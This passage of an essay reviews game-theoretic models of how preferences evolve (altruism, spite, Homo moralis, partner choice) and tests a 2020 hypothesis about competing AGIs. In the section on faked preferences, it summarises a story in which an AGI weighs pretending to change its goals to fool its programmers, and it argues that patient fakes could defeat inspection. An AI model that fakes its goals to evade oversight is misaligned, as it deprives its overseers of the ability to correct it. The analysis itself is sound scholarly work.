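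On the lake, the stable λ is 1.25, so a fisher's utility is her own payoff minus a fifth of the other's. When all fishers have this spiteful utility, each puts in an effort of 4.17 and earns 15.63, compared with the 16 that ordinary fishers would earn among themselves. Selection doesn't remove the spite, because an ordinary fisher who joined this population would earn only 15.58.

With *c* at +0.5, the model could represent two people on a joint project, each of whose work makes the other's more productive. The stable λ is 0.75, so each counts the other's payoff a third as much as their own. Two partners with these preferences each put in 7.5 and earn 46.9, while two purely selfish partners each put in 6.67 and earn 44.4.

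The first altruist in a selfish population can earn more than the average selfish person. When an altruist meets a selfish partner, the altruist puts in 7.27 and earns 44.6, while the partner puts in 6.82 and earns 46.5. The altruist earns less than the partner, but while altruists are rare, selfish people nearly always meet each other and earn 44.4. The altruist beats that average because even a selfish partner works harder alongside someone who is working hard. Alger and Weibull stress that altruists don't need to meet other altruists to gain this advantage.

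Alger and Weibull also give a more general rule for games in which preferences vary only in how altruistic or spiteful they are. Complements favour altruism, substitutes favour spite, and *Homo economicus* is stable if actions are neither. An altruist shifts its action in the direction that helps the other agent. When actions are complements, the other agent shifts the same way, which helps the altruist in return. Alger and Weibull suggest that populations that lived by hunting big game, where efforts are complements, might have evolved more altruism than populations that gathered scarce roots and berries. They offer no data for this, so it is at most a testable guess.

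Altruism makes agents agree more about which outcomes are better, but in Bester and Güth's model each agent still cares more about its own payoff than about the other's, because *c* is below 1. Spiteful fishers also share a preference type, but each wants the others to catch less.

### Almost any game and almost any departure

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, show that the instability of *Homo economicus* does not depend on the modeller choosing a particular motive, such as altruism, spite or a taste for sales. In their model, an agent's utility is its material payoff plus a "disposition", which can be almost any function of both agents' actions and an intensity *t*, as long as it is zero when *t* is zero. The disposition might be altruism, overconfidence, a concern for status or a liking for certain actions.

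Their theorem shows that, for almost every combination of a game and a disposition, a player with some non-zero intensity of that disposition earns more against *Homo economicus* than another *Homo economicus* would. It also shows that selection does not produce a population made up only of *Homo economicus*.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Actions vary continuously, like effort or price, and the equilibrium does not lie at the edge of the possible range.
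- Payoffs and dispositions are smooth functions (one can differentiate them three times, with continuous results).
- Agents see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium without randomising.
- Every intensity in some range around zero is present at the start, and types that earn more material payoff grow faster than types that earn less.

Heifetz and colleagues state the result for two players, but it carries over to any finite number.

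In the calculation above, the own-action effect vanishes at *t* = 0, so the proof only needs to show that the commitment effect almost never does. Where the commitment effect is zero, an arbitrarily small change in the payoffs or the disposition will make it non-zero. If a population approached pure *Homo economicus*, nearly every opponent would be *Homo economicus*, and some other type would earn more against such opponents. That type's share would then grow, contradicting the assumption that it was dying out.

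"Almost every" refers to the set of all mathematically possible games. Games in which people don't affect each other are a vanishingly small part of that set, but they aren't rare in life. The theorem also doesn't bound the size of the advantage. On the lake, the fisher who subtracts a fifth of the other's payoff earns 16.07 against ordinary fishers, about 0.4% more than ordinary fishers earn against each other. A modest loss in payoff from making one's preferences visible would cancel that gain.

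Games with only a few possible actions are one of two kinds that the proof does not cover. In these games a slight disposition may not change what anyone does, so an argument based on small changes in disposition does not work. A large change can still be an advantage. Alger and Weibull describe a contest in which two players who fight each lose 1, a player who fights gets 4 from one who backs down, and two who back down get 2 each. *Homo economicus* types fight two-thirds of the time and average 0.67 against each other. A newcomer who visibly always fights gets 4 from each of them, because they can see that the newcomer will fight and so they back down.

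Endlessly repeated games are harder to analyze because they usually have many equilibria. A slight change in preferences could move the players to any of several nearby equilibria, and the model doesn't determine which. This matters for the 2020 hypothesis because AGIs that deal with each other for years and build up reputations are playing that kind of game.

Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that a population won't end up purely self-interested. Alger and Weibull summarise it as showing that some non-zero intensity of a disposition will be stable, which is more than it proves. The theorem also covers almost any disposition. If a little of nearly any of them beats pure self-interest, many utility functions could replace it, which makes it hard to predict a single one.

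### When one type takes over

*The dynamic evolution of preferences*, a companion paper by Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), gives conditions under which one type does take over. Each pair of types must have exactly one equilibrium. Repeatedly eliminating any type that earns less than some other type against every remaining opponent must also leave only one type.

The duopoly shows how the crossing out works. Suppose a large population of firms meets in pairs, with values of *w* spread between −1 and 2. A firm's best *w* is minus a quarter of its rival's, so it always lies between −0.5 and 0.25. Whoever the rival is, a firm with a *w* above 0.25 earns less than a firm with 0.25, and a firm with a *w* below −0.5 earns less than a firm with −0.5. Selection therefore makes firms outside this range rare. Once they are rare, nearly all rivals have a *w* between −0.5 and 0.25, and the best replies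 to them lie between −0.0625 and 0.125. The range keeps shrinking until only 0 is left.

The population converges fully on one utility function from any starting mix that includes every type. But the utility function it converges on is a problem for the hypothesis.

Heifetz and colleagues use Bester and Güth's payoffs in an example where people vary in optimism instead of altruism. A person of type *t* believes that *b* is *b* + *t*. The population converges on *t* = *c*²*b*/(4 − 2*c* − *c*²), which is positive whenever *c* isn't zero. Optimists put in more effort than they should. The other person responds by doing less if efforts are substitutes and more if they are complements, and either response benefits the optimist. Moderate optimism therefore takes over in both cases, whereas altruism does so in only one.

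On the lake, the winning type is a fisher who thinks *b* is 10.53 when it is 10. In the model, she is equivalent to a fisher with accurate beliefs who gets pleasure worth 0.53 from each unit of effort. Her effort is 4.21, slightly more than the spiteful fishers' 4.17.

The same lake can therefore produce fishers who dislike each other or fishers who love fishing, depending on which kind of variation selection acted on. Each population converges on a single utility function, but the two functions have little in common. If the game had been a joint project instead of a lake, the first population would have become altruists. If AGIs could rewrite themselves freely, they would have many more options than either population had, and we can't predict from these one-dimensional models which they would choose.

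An agent could also commit to an action instead of adopting a special utility function. In the duopoly, a manager with unbreakable orders to make 5 units influences a profit-maximising rival just as much as one whose *w* is −0.25. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* compares the two kinds of commitment when complicated strategies carry a penalty. In a single game, selection favours the simple fixed action. Across several games, an agent would need a separate instruction for each, and if the penalty for those instructions is large enough, maximising a utility function that takes others' payoffs into account is stable again. This second case presumably applies to an AGI that faces many different situations. Fixed actions are also dangerous when both rivals commit to them. If both managers had orders to make 5 units, the price would fall to 2 and neither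 firm would make a profit.

### More competitors

The 2020 hypothesis is about many AGIs, while most of these models have two agents in each encounter. Fershtman and Judd also prove that as the number of firms grows, the equilibrium *w* approaches 1, so managers go back to maximising profit.

With the same demand and costs as before, the equilibrium *w* is 0 for two or three firms, 0.55 for ten, and 0.95 for a hundred. A firm with a hundredth of the market can still make the others react, but its sales are so small that it gains little from the effect on the price. In the limit of perfect competition, price equals the lowest possible average cost, and a firm that produces any quantity other than the most profitable one makes a loss.

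Miller and colleagues compare their AGIs' situation to perfect competition, but in Fershtman and Judd's model, perfect competition has the opposite result from the one Miller and colleagues predict. Firms stop trying to influence each other through their managers' objectives and converge on *Homo economicus*.

The two conclusions can both be right, because the commitment effect depends on how many agents take part in each encounter. Fershtman and Judd's firms all sell into one market. In the model of Miller and colleagues, as on the lake, each agent deals with one partner at a time, and that partner's reaction matters just as much in a population of a million as in one of ten. The commitment effect could therefore shape AGIs' goals, however many AGIs there are, if they mostly bargain in pairs, but it would have almost no effect if they mostly compete for energy or customers in one large market.

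## Models in which preferences are hidden, half visible or faked

The spiteful fisher on Alger's lake does well only because the others can see that she is spiteful. If they take her for an ordinary fisher, they keep their effort at 4. Given her spite, her best reply is an effort of 4.5. This earns her 15.75, less than the 16 that ordinary fishers earn among themselves, so selection removes her spite.

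Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, built a model that covers both of these cases and everything in between. People from a very large population meet at random in pairs and play a game with a few possible actions. The material payoffs are the same for everyone, but people may have any utility function over the outcomes, rather than differing only in a trait such as altruism or optimism. Each player sees the other's preferences with probability *p*, independently of whether the other sees theirs. A player who doesn't see them knows only how common each type is. The players then reach a Nash equilibrium, given their preferences and information.

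A population is stable in this model if all its types earn the same on average, and if a few newcomers of any type neither earn more than the residents nor make the residents behave very differently. Newcomers who earn as much as the residents can stay, and there are always some, because many utility functions lead to the same behaviour. For this reason, Tu and Juang (2018), who extend the model to several populations in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, look for outcomes that last rather than one surviving type. So even the strongest results here can't show that agents converge on one utility function.

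In these results, a strategy is efficient if people could not earn more by all using a different one. An equilibrium is strict if each player would do worse by choosing anything else.

| Chance of seeing the other's preferences | A stable outcome has to be | What is sure to be stable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | efficient | efficient strict equilibria |
| just below 1 | efficient, if nobody randomises | efficient strict equilibria |
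| just above 0 | a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs, if nobody randomises | efficient strict equilibria |
| 0 | a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs | all strict equilibria |

### Newcomers who recognise each other

A prisoner's dilemma shows why an outcome must be efficient to be stable when preferences are fully visible. Two players who cooperate earn 2 each and two who defect earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns nothing. *Homo economicus* always defects, so each member of a population of that type earns 1 per meeting.

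Alger and Weibull introduce a newcomer whose utility equals its material payoff, except that it values mutual cooperation at 7. It prefers to cooperate if its partner is more than 25% likely to cooperate. When it sees that its partner is *Homo economicus*, it expects defection and defects too, so each earns 1. When two newcomers see each other, they can both cooperate and earn 2 each.

If newcomers make up a share ε of the population, they average (1 − ε) × 1 + ε × 2 = 1 + ε, while the residents earn 1. (Alger and Weibull's survey gives 2 − ε, which swaps the two shares.) At 1% of the population, the newcomers earn 1.01, and their lead grows as they spread. The commitment effect doesn't contribute to this lead, because the residents defect whatever they see.

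Arthur Robson described this trick in 1990 as a secret handshake. It works against any inefficient outcome, because newcomers can act like residents when they meet residents and do something better when they meet each other.

The newcomer that values mutual cooperation at 7 is still vulnerable once it is common, because it will cooperate with a partner who visibly cooperates only 30% of the time, and that partner earns 3.4 from it. Alger and Weibull report that mutual cooperation can be stable in this game, but only if residents are choosier about when they cooperate. One suitable type is indifferent between cooperating and defecting when its partner is certain to cooperate, and otherwise prefers to defect, so a partner who might defect earns at most 1.

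Efficiency is not always enough for stability, and some games have no stable outcome. A small example, not from the paper, shows how this can happen. Two people do a job in which one leads and the other follows. The leader earns 3 and the follower 1, but if both choose the same role, they earn nothing. If everyone behaves alike, the best they can do is each toss a coin to choose a role, and each then earns 1 on average.

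Whatever the residents want, some newcomer can earn more than 1. Residents who are willing to toss a coin must be indifferent between the roles when their partner tosses one too, so they may choose a side if their partner visibly leans towards one role. If they follow when their partner leans towards leading, a newcomer who always leads earns 3. If they follow when their partner leans towards following, a newcomer who leads 49% of the time earns 3 × 0.49 = 1.47. If they don't care about any of the outcomes, they may also follow a newcomer who always leads.

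### When nobody can see

When preferences are hidden, people can't treat partners differently according to what those partners want, so everyone faces the same mix of behaviour. A person who chooses the materially best reply to that mix then earns at least as much as anyone else. If the residents choose anything else, *Homo economicus* can enter the population and earn more than they do. A stable outcome therefore has to be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs.

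Gamba (2011) recounts in *On the Evolution of Preferences* that two papers from 2001, one by Ely and Yilankaya and the other by Ok and Vega-Redondo, had already reached results of this kind. Types that behave differently from *Homo economicus* lose out, but types that happen to behave the same way earn the same, so *Homo economicus* need not be the only survivor.

Hidden preferences can also keep a population stuck in a bad equilibrium. Suppose two people each earn 2 if both use a new technical standard, 1 if both use the old one, and nothing if they use different ones. When everyone uses the old standard, newcomers who always use the new one earn less than the residents until they make up a third of the population. If preferences were visible, the newcomers could use the old standard with residents and the new one with each other, and they would earn more than the residents from the start.

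The argument for *Homo economicus* needs a large population, because people never meet themselves. Alger and Weibull describe an example by Huck and Oechssler in which one person proposes how to split 2 and the other accepts or rejects. If the other rejects, neither gets anything. Suppose the only possible offers are an even split and 0.1, and ten people play both roles with random partners. Nine are *Homo economicus*, and the tenth would rather reject the unfair offer of 0.1 than accept it.

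All ten make unfair offers, since most people accept them. The tenth person earns 1.9 as proposer, because everyone she meets accepts, and nothing as responder, because she rejects unfair offers. The others each have one chance in nine of proposing to her and getting nothing. They average about 1.69 as proposers and 0.1 as responders, for a total of 1.79, so her hidden taste for revenge puts her ahead. In a population of 100, the others average 1.98 while she still earns 1.9, so she falls behind. Ok and Vega-Redondo proved for a broad class of games that *Homo economicus* is stable once the population is large enough. In a hyper-competitive environment, the exception for small populations would matter only if very few AGIs were left.

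These results also assume that people's expectations about each other are correct. Gamba objects that players may never find out that their expectations are wrong. Her example is a game in which two players take turns to stop or continue. The first and second players earn 1 and 0 respectively if the game stops on the first turn, 0 and 2 if it stops on the second, 3 and 1 if it stops on the third, and 2 and 4 if nobody stops. Altruists, who want the largest total, always continue. Selfish players who expect others to stop will stop at the first opportunity, so those who move first never learn how many partners would have continued.

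If half the population is altruistic and people play each role equally often, altruists earn 1.5 on average and selfish players earn 1, so altruism survives here without being visible. But a selfish player with correct beliefs would earn 1.75, so altruism is safe only as long as the selfish players stay mistaken. AGIs that are good at predicting each other seem unlikely to stay mistaken. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* also criticises the equilibrium assumption, but for restricting the strategies agents can use.

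### A little visibility

Even a small chance of seeing an opponent's preferences can destabilize an inefficient equilibrium, though it makes little difference to an efficient strict one.

Suppose that players in the prisoner's dilemma see each other's preferences with a probability of only 0.1. Newcomers cooperate when they see that their partner is a newcomer, and defect otherwise. They lose nothing against *Homo economicus*, since both defect. When two newcomers meet, each cooperates with probability *p*, so their average payoff is

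2*p*² + 4*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + 2*p* − *p*².

This is 1.19 when *p* is 0.1, and above 1 for any positive *p*. A newcomer who recognises its partner can't be sure that the partner has recognised it, so it has to value mutual cooperation more highly when *p* is low. When *p* is 0.1, that value has to rise from 7 to at least 13. But the model allows every utility function, so such a type exists for any positive *p*. Tu and Juang give an example with separate populations in which mutual defection is likewise unstable at any positive chance of seeing preferences.

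The advantage is very small at first. If 1% of the population are newcomers and *p* is 0.1, they average 1.0019. The advantage also depends on newcomers never mistaking a resident for one of their own. If they always recognise each other but make that mistake in 2% of their meetings with residents, they cooperate with people who defect, and their average drops to about 0.99, while the residents earn slightly more than 1. This mistake does more harm than failing to recognise another newcomer, which only loses a chance to cooperate, because nearly everyone is a resident. Tu and Juang report that Pardo (2017) added false impressions to the model and found that all strict equilibria are stable if the impressions are unreliable enough.

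The effect of visibility is also more gradual in games where actions vary continuously. Heifetz and colleagues adapted their method to imperfectly observed preferences, including a case in which people see each other's types in only some of their meetings. *Homo economicus* loses almost nothing by changing its preferences slightly, so even occasional visibility can make a change worthwhile, though a smaller one than under full visibility. If fishers see each other's types in half of their meetings, the stable amount of spite on the lake falls from a fifth of the other's payoff to about a ninth.

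Agents with different roles may get stuck in inefficient outcomes more easily. Tu and Juang study populations such as buyers and sellers, who only meet people from the other group. When preferences are almost perfectly visible, an outcome can be stable even though a change would help one side without hurting the other. Tu and Juang can rule out only outcomes where a change would help everyone.

### Meeting one's own kind unawares

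Newcomers can benefit from dealing with each other without recognising anyone, provided they meet often enough. Relatives, neighbours and people who went to the same school deal with each other more than they would by chance, and often share values. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, combined this kind of assortative matching with hidden preferences.

Alger and Weibull measure assortment by σ, which is a resident's chance of meeting another resident minus a rare newcomer's chance of meeting a resident. It is 0 when people meet at random and 1 when each type meets only its own type. In their survey, they cite Theodore Bergstrom's calculation that σ is one half for siblings when a trait is rare and a child needs only one copy of a gene to have it.

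Let π(*x*, *y*) again be the material payoff of a person who chooses *x* when the other chooses *y*. A rare newcomer who chooses *x* among residents who choose *y* meets its own type with probability σ. It therefore earns on average

(1 − σ)π(*x*, *y*) + σπ(*x*, *x*).

Alger and Weibull considered a person whose utility function has the same form:

(1 − κ)π(*x*, *y*) + κπ(*x*, *x*).

They call this type *Homo moralis* and κ its degree of morality. The term π(*x*, *x*) is what the person would earn if the other person acted the same way. They liken this to Immanuel Kant's rule to act only as one could want everyone to act. The type is *Homo economicus* when κ is 0, and when κ is 1 it chooses whatever would be best if both people did it.

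They prove that *Homo moralis* with κ equal to σ is stable against every type that would behave differently, and that populations of those other types are unstable. As the two formulas show, residents with κ equal to σ already choose the action that would earn a rare newcomer the most, so a newcomer can at best match them.

For example, suppose π = *x* + *y* − *x*². Each unit of effort adds 1 to both people's payoffs, and the person who puts in *x* also loses *x*². *Homo moralis* maximises (1 − κ)(*x* + *y* − *x*²) + κ(2*x* − *x*²), which rises with *x* as long as 1 + κ − 2*x* is positive, so its best effort is (1 + κ)/2. Selfish people put in 0.5 and earn 0.75 each. People with κ = 1 put in 1 and earn 1 each, the most that two people who act alike can earn.

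If σ is 0.5, the stable effort is 0.75 and the residents earn about 0.94. A selfish newcomer earns 1 with a resident but only 0.75 with another selfish newcomer. It meets each half the time, so it averages 0.875. A newcomer with κ at 1 earns 0.75 with a resident and 1 with its own type, which also averages 0.875. Without assortment, selfish newcomers would do better than the same residents, because they would earn 1 in nearly every meeting.

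This result comes closer to a universal utility function than the models with visible preferences, where the winning preferences depend on the game. The stable κ depends only on who meets whom. But *Homo moralis* doesn't fit the prediction of Miller and colleagues, because it succeeds even though others can't see its preferences, so those preferences can't have spread by leading others to treat it well.

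Behaviour in a single game would not identify *Homo moralis* either. In the example, an altruist who adds κ times the other person's payoff to their own puts in (1 + κ)/2, the same amount as *Homo moralis*. In the game with two standards, an altruist among people who use the old standard keeps using it, because switching alone would hurt both sides. *Homo moralis* switches if κ is above one half, because it gives enough weight to what would happen if the other person switched too.

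Competition can also make the morality irrelevant. In a two-person game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, two players who use the same strategy get the same payoff whichever strategy it is. The moral term is therefore constant, and so, as Alger and Weibull point out, *Homo moralis* behaves exactly like *Homo economicus* unless κ is 1. Copies of one AGI that mostly dealt with each other would have a high σ, but this would not soften their behaviour in such a game.

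### Why not just pretend?

The models with visible preferences assume that people can see them. Larry Samuelson objected to this in 2001. As Gamba quotes him, the indirect evolutionary approach could meet this objection only if visibility were "endogenously determined within the model", meaning that the model has to explain it. In 2011, Samuelson and Robson added that the approach produces no new results when preferences are hidden. They suggested modelling how signals of preferences and reactions to them evolve together.

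If people benefit from looking like a certain type, Alger and Weibull ask, wouldn't they benefit even more from looking like that type while maximising their own material payoff? In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose that real cooperators cooperate with anyone who looks like a cooperator, but a share *m* of those who look like cooperators are fakes who always defect. Real cooperators earn 2(1 − *m*), while fakes earn 4(1 − *m*) + *m*. The fakes earn more at every *m*, so they spread until they have replaced all the real cooperators, and everyone earns 1 again. Blushing and uncontrollable anger may be honest signals because people find them hard to produce at will, but this leaves open what keeps them hard to fake.

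*Coevolution of deception and preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2020) models how the ability to deceive evolves alongside preferences. Greater sophistication is costly, but it lets players deceive less sophisticated partners about their preferences and intentions in some meetings. In the other meetings, players see each other's true preferences. Essentially only efficient outcomes can be stable. Under some further conditions, an efficient outcome is stable if and only if the gain from deviating is smaller than the effective cost of deception.

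In the prisoner's dilemma, someone who defects against a cooperator gains 2. If a sophisticated person can get away with this in a tenth of their meetings, they gain an average of 0.2 per meeting, so cooperation is safe only if the extra sophistication lowers their payoff by more than that. Cooperation can therefore survive deception, but only if deception is unreliable or carries a large payoff penalty.

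An earlier version of the paper, *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2014), found less room for cooperation. An outcome in which nobody randomises was stable essentially only if it was both efficient and a Nash equilibrium, which excludes mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone in such a stable population was equally good at deceiving, but different abilities to deceive could coexist where people randomised.

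For AGIs, the condition in the 2020 version makes the cost of deception central to the convergence hypothesis. Miller and colleagues answer the problem of pretence by pointing to code inspection and to the way choices reveal goals, both of which raise that cost. But choices reveal a goal only if an agent faking it would choose differently from a sincere one, and a patient fake can behave just as a sincere agent would until the prize is big enough. Inspection looks more promising because an AGI's code might show what it would do in situations that have not yet come up.

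The story that opens their paper gives less reason to trust inspection. In it, an AGI considers pretending to change its utility function while keeping the old one. It decides against this because, at its current level of intelligence, its programmers would be too likely to catch it. A more intelligent AGI might decide to pretend, unless the inspectors had improved as well.

Later in the story, the AGI has actually changed its goals, but it worries that its past self secretly installed a mechanism to change them back and planted false memories to hide it. It uses considerable computing power to search for the mechanism but never becomes certain that there isn't one. An AGI that can't rule out such a mechanism in its own code can hardly prove to a rival that none exists.

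Hyper-competition makes the problem worse, because a single successful betrayal could decide which AGI survives. To deter deception, its disadvantages would then have to outweigh the value of survival. Miller and colleagues' AGIs also spend much of their new computing power on appearing trustworthy, whether or not they are, which could reduce those disadvantages just when the gain from deception is greatest. If AGIs stopped believing what they saw of each other's goals, the results for hidden preferences would apply, and these favour *Homo economicus* in a large population whose members meet at random.

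## Models in which agents choose their partners

Miller and colleagues describe a choice between two potential allies. Bill gives 50% of the weight in his utility function to not betraying his friends, and Cindy gives 51%. Other things being equal, most people would choose Cindy. Bill could become the preferred ally by raising his weight to 52%, and Cindy could respond by raising hers to 53%, so competition might keep pushing preferences towards pleasing partners.

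The economic models described so far can't test this, because their agents don't choose whom they deal with. They meet at random or, in the *Homo moralis* model, meet their own type at a fixed rate.

Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, describe Frank's model as one in which people get some information about each other's types, similar people pair up, and each pair deals only once. Because partners never meet again, the hope of future business gives them no reason to be honest. People do well if their preferences commit them to honesty and they can recognise others with the same preferences.

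In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, committed cooperators who find each other earn 2 each, and the remaining defectors earn 1 each. But as in the trust game, a conscience stronger than the deal requires brings no further gain. Recognition alone would therefore not start a race between Bill and Cindy, because a race requires partners who can always offer a little more.

### How far the bidding goes

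Biologists have studied races of this kind. *Game theory in biology* reviews Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein's concept of a biological market, in which some organisms make offers and others choose between them. For example, certain insects offer nutritious secretions to ants, and the ants' foraging protects the insects from enemies. *Biological trade and markets* describes how, if the choosers look for generosity, the others compete to be the most generous. Gilbert Roberts named this competitive altruism. *Runaway Competition* (Wild and Cojocaru, 2016) gives a human example, the potlatch, a feast at which First Nations people on the northwest coast of North America competed by giving gifts, sometimes to the point of economic collapse.

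Nicolas Baumard and colleagues argued that partner choice leads to fairness. Roberts (2013) replied in *Competitive morality* that mutual benefit explains only part of morality and that people also invest strategically in being desirable partners. In *Why cooperation is not running away*, Geoffroy, Baumard and André (2019) modelled when partner choice leads to fairness and when it leads to strategic investment.

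In one version of the model, a person's payoff is what the partner gives minus *c* times the square of what the person gives. Suppose *c* is 0.05 and people without a partner earn nothing. Two people who each give 10 earn 10 − 5 = 5, the most that two equally generous people can earn. Someone who gives 11 to a partner who gives 10 earns only 3.95, but that is better than being rejected in favour of someone more generous. The same reasoning applies at each higher level until both people give 20 and each earn 20 − 20 = 0.

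Geoffroy and colleagues found that when people can change partners easily and each person has a fixed standard for accepting a partner, cooperation rises until it yields no net benefit. This matches what Miller and colleagues expect of AGIs in a hyper-competitive environment.

The result changes if people who give more also demand more from a partner. Someone who gives 11 then accepts only a partner who also gives 11, and each of them earns 4.95. Two people who give 10 still earn 5 each, so outbidding them no longer brings an advantage. As the loss from changing partners approaches zero, cooperation settles at the level that is best for the pair.

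*A nice twist on partner choice theory* (Akcay 2018) gives two reasons the race may end early even with fixed standards. An animal that might die before it finds another partner has reason to accept a worse one. The animals still looking for partners are also less generous than average, because most of the generous ones already have partners. It is hard to say how the first would affect AGIs on the edge of survival, because both being choosy and being rejected would endanger them.

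Diminishing returns also limit how much help this competition produces. Pat Barclay's earlier model, in which everyone competes for everyone else's help, seemed to show that help keeps growing with population size. Wild and Cojocaru corrected the model and found that help levels off.

How much people give then depends on how strongly others favour the generous. Suppose that the benefit from receiving help can never exceed 1 and is 0.5 when a person receives 0.5. Suppose also that two equally large groups compete, and that everyone within a group gives the same amount. If giving twice as much attracts twice as much help, everyone gives about 0.21 and has a net gain of 0.09. If it attracts eight times as much, everyone gives 0.5 and gains nothing, and if others favour the generous even more strongly, everyone loses.

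Often one group drops out and gives nothing, especially if it starts far behind. Similarly, some people in Voldemort's city accept death instead of competing. So competition for partners need not make everyone alike, even if some agents compete to the end.

### Help that nobody sees

An agent can be chosen for its generosity without caring about its partner. Barclay (2007), in *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans*, suggested that public generosity may work as a costly signal that a person intends to cooperate, and such a signal is useful only if somebody sees it.

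*Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* (Barclay, 2025) models help that a partner may never find out about. Suppose two people each gain 2 per round from cooperating, and their partnership has a 90% chance of surviving each round. It lasts ten rounds on average, so it is worth 20 to each of them. One of them can secretly remove the 10% risk of losing the other this round. If the partner can't be replaced, removing that risk is worth 10% of 20, or 2. If there is an 80% chance of finding an equally good replacement, removing it is worth only 0.4, so giving up 1 to do so is no longer worthwhile.

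If others are watching and would stop cooperating with anyone who failed to help, the rescuer clearly gains more than they lose by helping. Partner choice therefore tends to make people help more when they are observed and less when they are not.

How partner choice affects AGIs depends largely on what their partners can observe. If partners judge an AGI only by the conduct they see, competition to be chosen rewards it for being helpful in public and abandoning its allies in private. If they can read its utility function, they can also tell what it would do in private, so real concern for its allies makes it a more attractive partner.

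Cheats can also benefit from the freedom to change partners, because they can exploit one victim after another. *Game theory in biology* lists better detection of cheats and lower payoffs from switching partners as remedies. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) notes that partners find it harder to discipline each other when either can leave.

### Selfish and efficient hunters

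Most of these biological models are about how much agents give. Wang and Wu instead study which preferences do well when people choose both their partners and how to act together. Their model has a very large population, and at first everyone can see everyone else's type. Two people may agree to let a coin toss decide what each does, but each must still want to follow the agreement once the coin has landed. An outcome is stable if every pair has an agreement of this kind and no two people would both prefer to leave their partners and make a new one together.

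Suppose, in a variation on one of their examples, that people hunt in pairs. If one drives the animals towards the other, who shoots them, the driver earns 2 and the shooter 8. If both shoot, they earn 3 each, and if both drive, they earn 1 each.

Selfish hunters both shoot, because each gets more by shooting, whatever the other does. They would get 5 on average if they tossed a coin for the roles, but whoever lost the toss would shoot anyway, to get 3 instead of 2. Finding another selfish partner doesn't help, because both hunters would shoot again.

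Selfish people are at no disadvantage if they can keep to an agreement that produces the largest possible total payoff. In the earlier game with two technical standards, random meetings kept people stuck with the old standard. When people can choose their partners, two of them can leave their current partners and adopt the new standard together.

What Wang and Wu call an efficient type wants to maximize the pair's total and doesn't care who gets it. Two efficient hunters can toss a coin and keep to the result, so they average 5. Their weakness is that they are just as willing to drive every time.

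Suppose there are 100 efficient hunters and 100 rivals. The rivals also insist that one person drives and the other shoots, but as long as that happens, they want as much as possible for themselves. Forty hunters of each kind are in mixed pairs, where the efficient hunter always drives. The others are paired with their own kind and toss a coin to decide who drives. The efficient hunters average 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.8, while the rivals average 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.2.

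This outcome is stable because the efficient hunters in mixed pairs see that their pair produces a total of 10 and don't want to leave. Selection will make them rarer, even though every pair produces as much as it can.

One compromise between the two motives is for a hunter's utility to be her own payoff plus β times her partner's, with β between 0 and 1. If she loses the toss, driving is worth 2 + 8β to her and shooting is worth 3 + 3β, so she keeps to the agreement if β is at least 0.2. She will also leave a partner who always makes her drive, because sharing the roles with someone like herself is worth 5 + 5β, which is more than 2 + 8β when β is below 1. Any β from 0.2 to just below 1 therefore does well in this hunt.

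But another hunt might need a different β. If the driver earns 1, the shooter earns 9 and two shooters earn 4 each, β has to be at least 0.6, and if two shooters earn 4.9 each instead, it has to be above 0.95. Wang and Wu show that for every β between 0 and 1, there is some game in which a type with that weight plays inefficiently and loses ground. A hunter with a β of exactly 1 is an efficient type but can be exploited. Bill's 50% and Cindy's 51% are weights of roughly this kind, so neither would be best in every game.

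### Two types that hold their own

Wang and Wu call the rivals in the hunt *morally constrained selfish*. Their utility is their own material payoff if the pair reaches the largest possible total payoff, and zero otherwise. A hunter of this type who loses the toss will drive, because if she also shot, the total would fall to 6 and her payoff of 3 would give her zero utility. If a partner makes her drive every time, she leaves to pair with an equally dissatisfied hunter of her type, and they toss coins.

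Hunters of this type therefore never average less than 5. Since no pair can produce more than 10, the population can't average more than 5, so no other type can do better. The same argument works for any game in the model.

A *parochial efficient* type wants the largest total for the pair, but only if the partner is of its own type. It gets no utility from dealing with anyone else. Parochial hunters leave all other partners and hunt with each other, so no other type can take advantage of them. If one of them always drives, selection is unaffected, because the partner who gains is also parochial and the type still averages 5. Alger and Weibull treated the rate at which similar people meet as given, whereas here it results from the agents' preferences.

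When types are hidden, the parochial type keeps its advantage but the morally constrained one can lose it. People in this version see only public labels, and they know how common each type is among the holders of a label. A morally constrained hunter who always drives and earns 2 would like to leave with one of her own type and toss coins, but some people with her label are of a rival type that might accept her offer and then shoot regardless of the toss. With such a rival, she gets 2 if the toss assigns her to drive. If it assigns her to shoot, both shoot and she values the result at 0. On average, her offer is worth 1 to her if such a rival accepts it and 5 if one of her own type does.

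If *q* is the chance that the other person is of her own type, making the offer is worth 1 + 4*q* to her. Driving where she is now is worth 2, so she stays if *q* is below a quarter. A parochial hunter in her place gets no utility from her present partner, so staying is worth zero to her and making the offer is worth 10*q*. She will make the offer however small *q* is and whatever the rivals might do.

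The result depends on moves being free. If changing partners meant losing any real payoff, a parochial hunter with only a tiny chance of finding her own type would stay put too. Wang and Wu also assume that everyone knows how each pair currently behaves, even if they can't see the types. This assumption largely rules out the patient fakes of the previous section.

### Accommodation with limits

In these models, partner choice does not favour unlimited accommodation. An agent that gives its partners whatever they ask for is at best an efficient type, and self-interested agents exploit it. The types that persist are good partners to agents like themselves, and they leave when a deal is bad for them or their group. The plastic standards of Geoffroy and colleagues work similarly, since a generous person who expects equal generosity has no reason to outbid everyone else. If Cindy gave 51% to any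 ally, her allies would gain more from it than she would.

Miller and colleagues' prediction would also not apply well to an AGI that cared only about its own type. Such an AGI would treat its own type well and refuse to deal with other types, so it would gain little by making a good impression on them.

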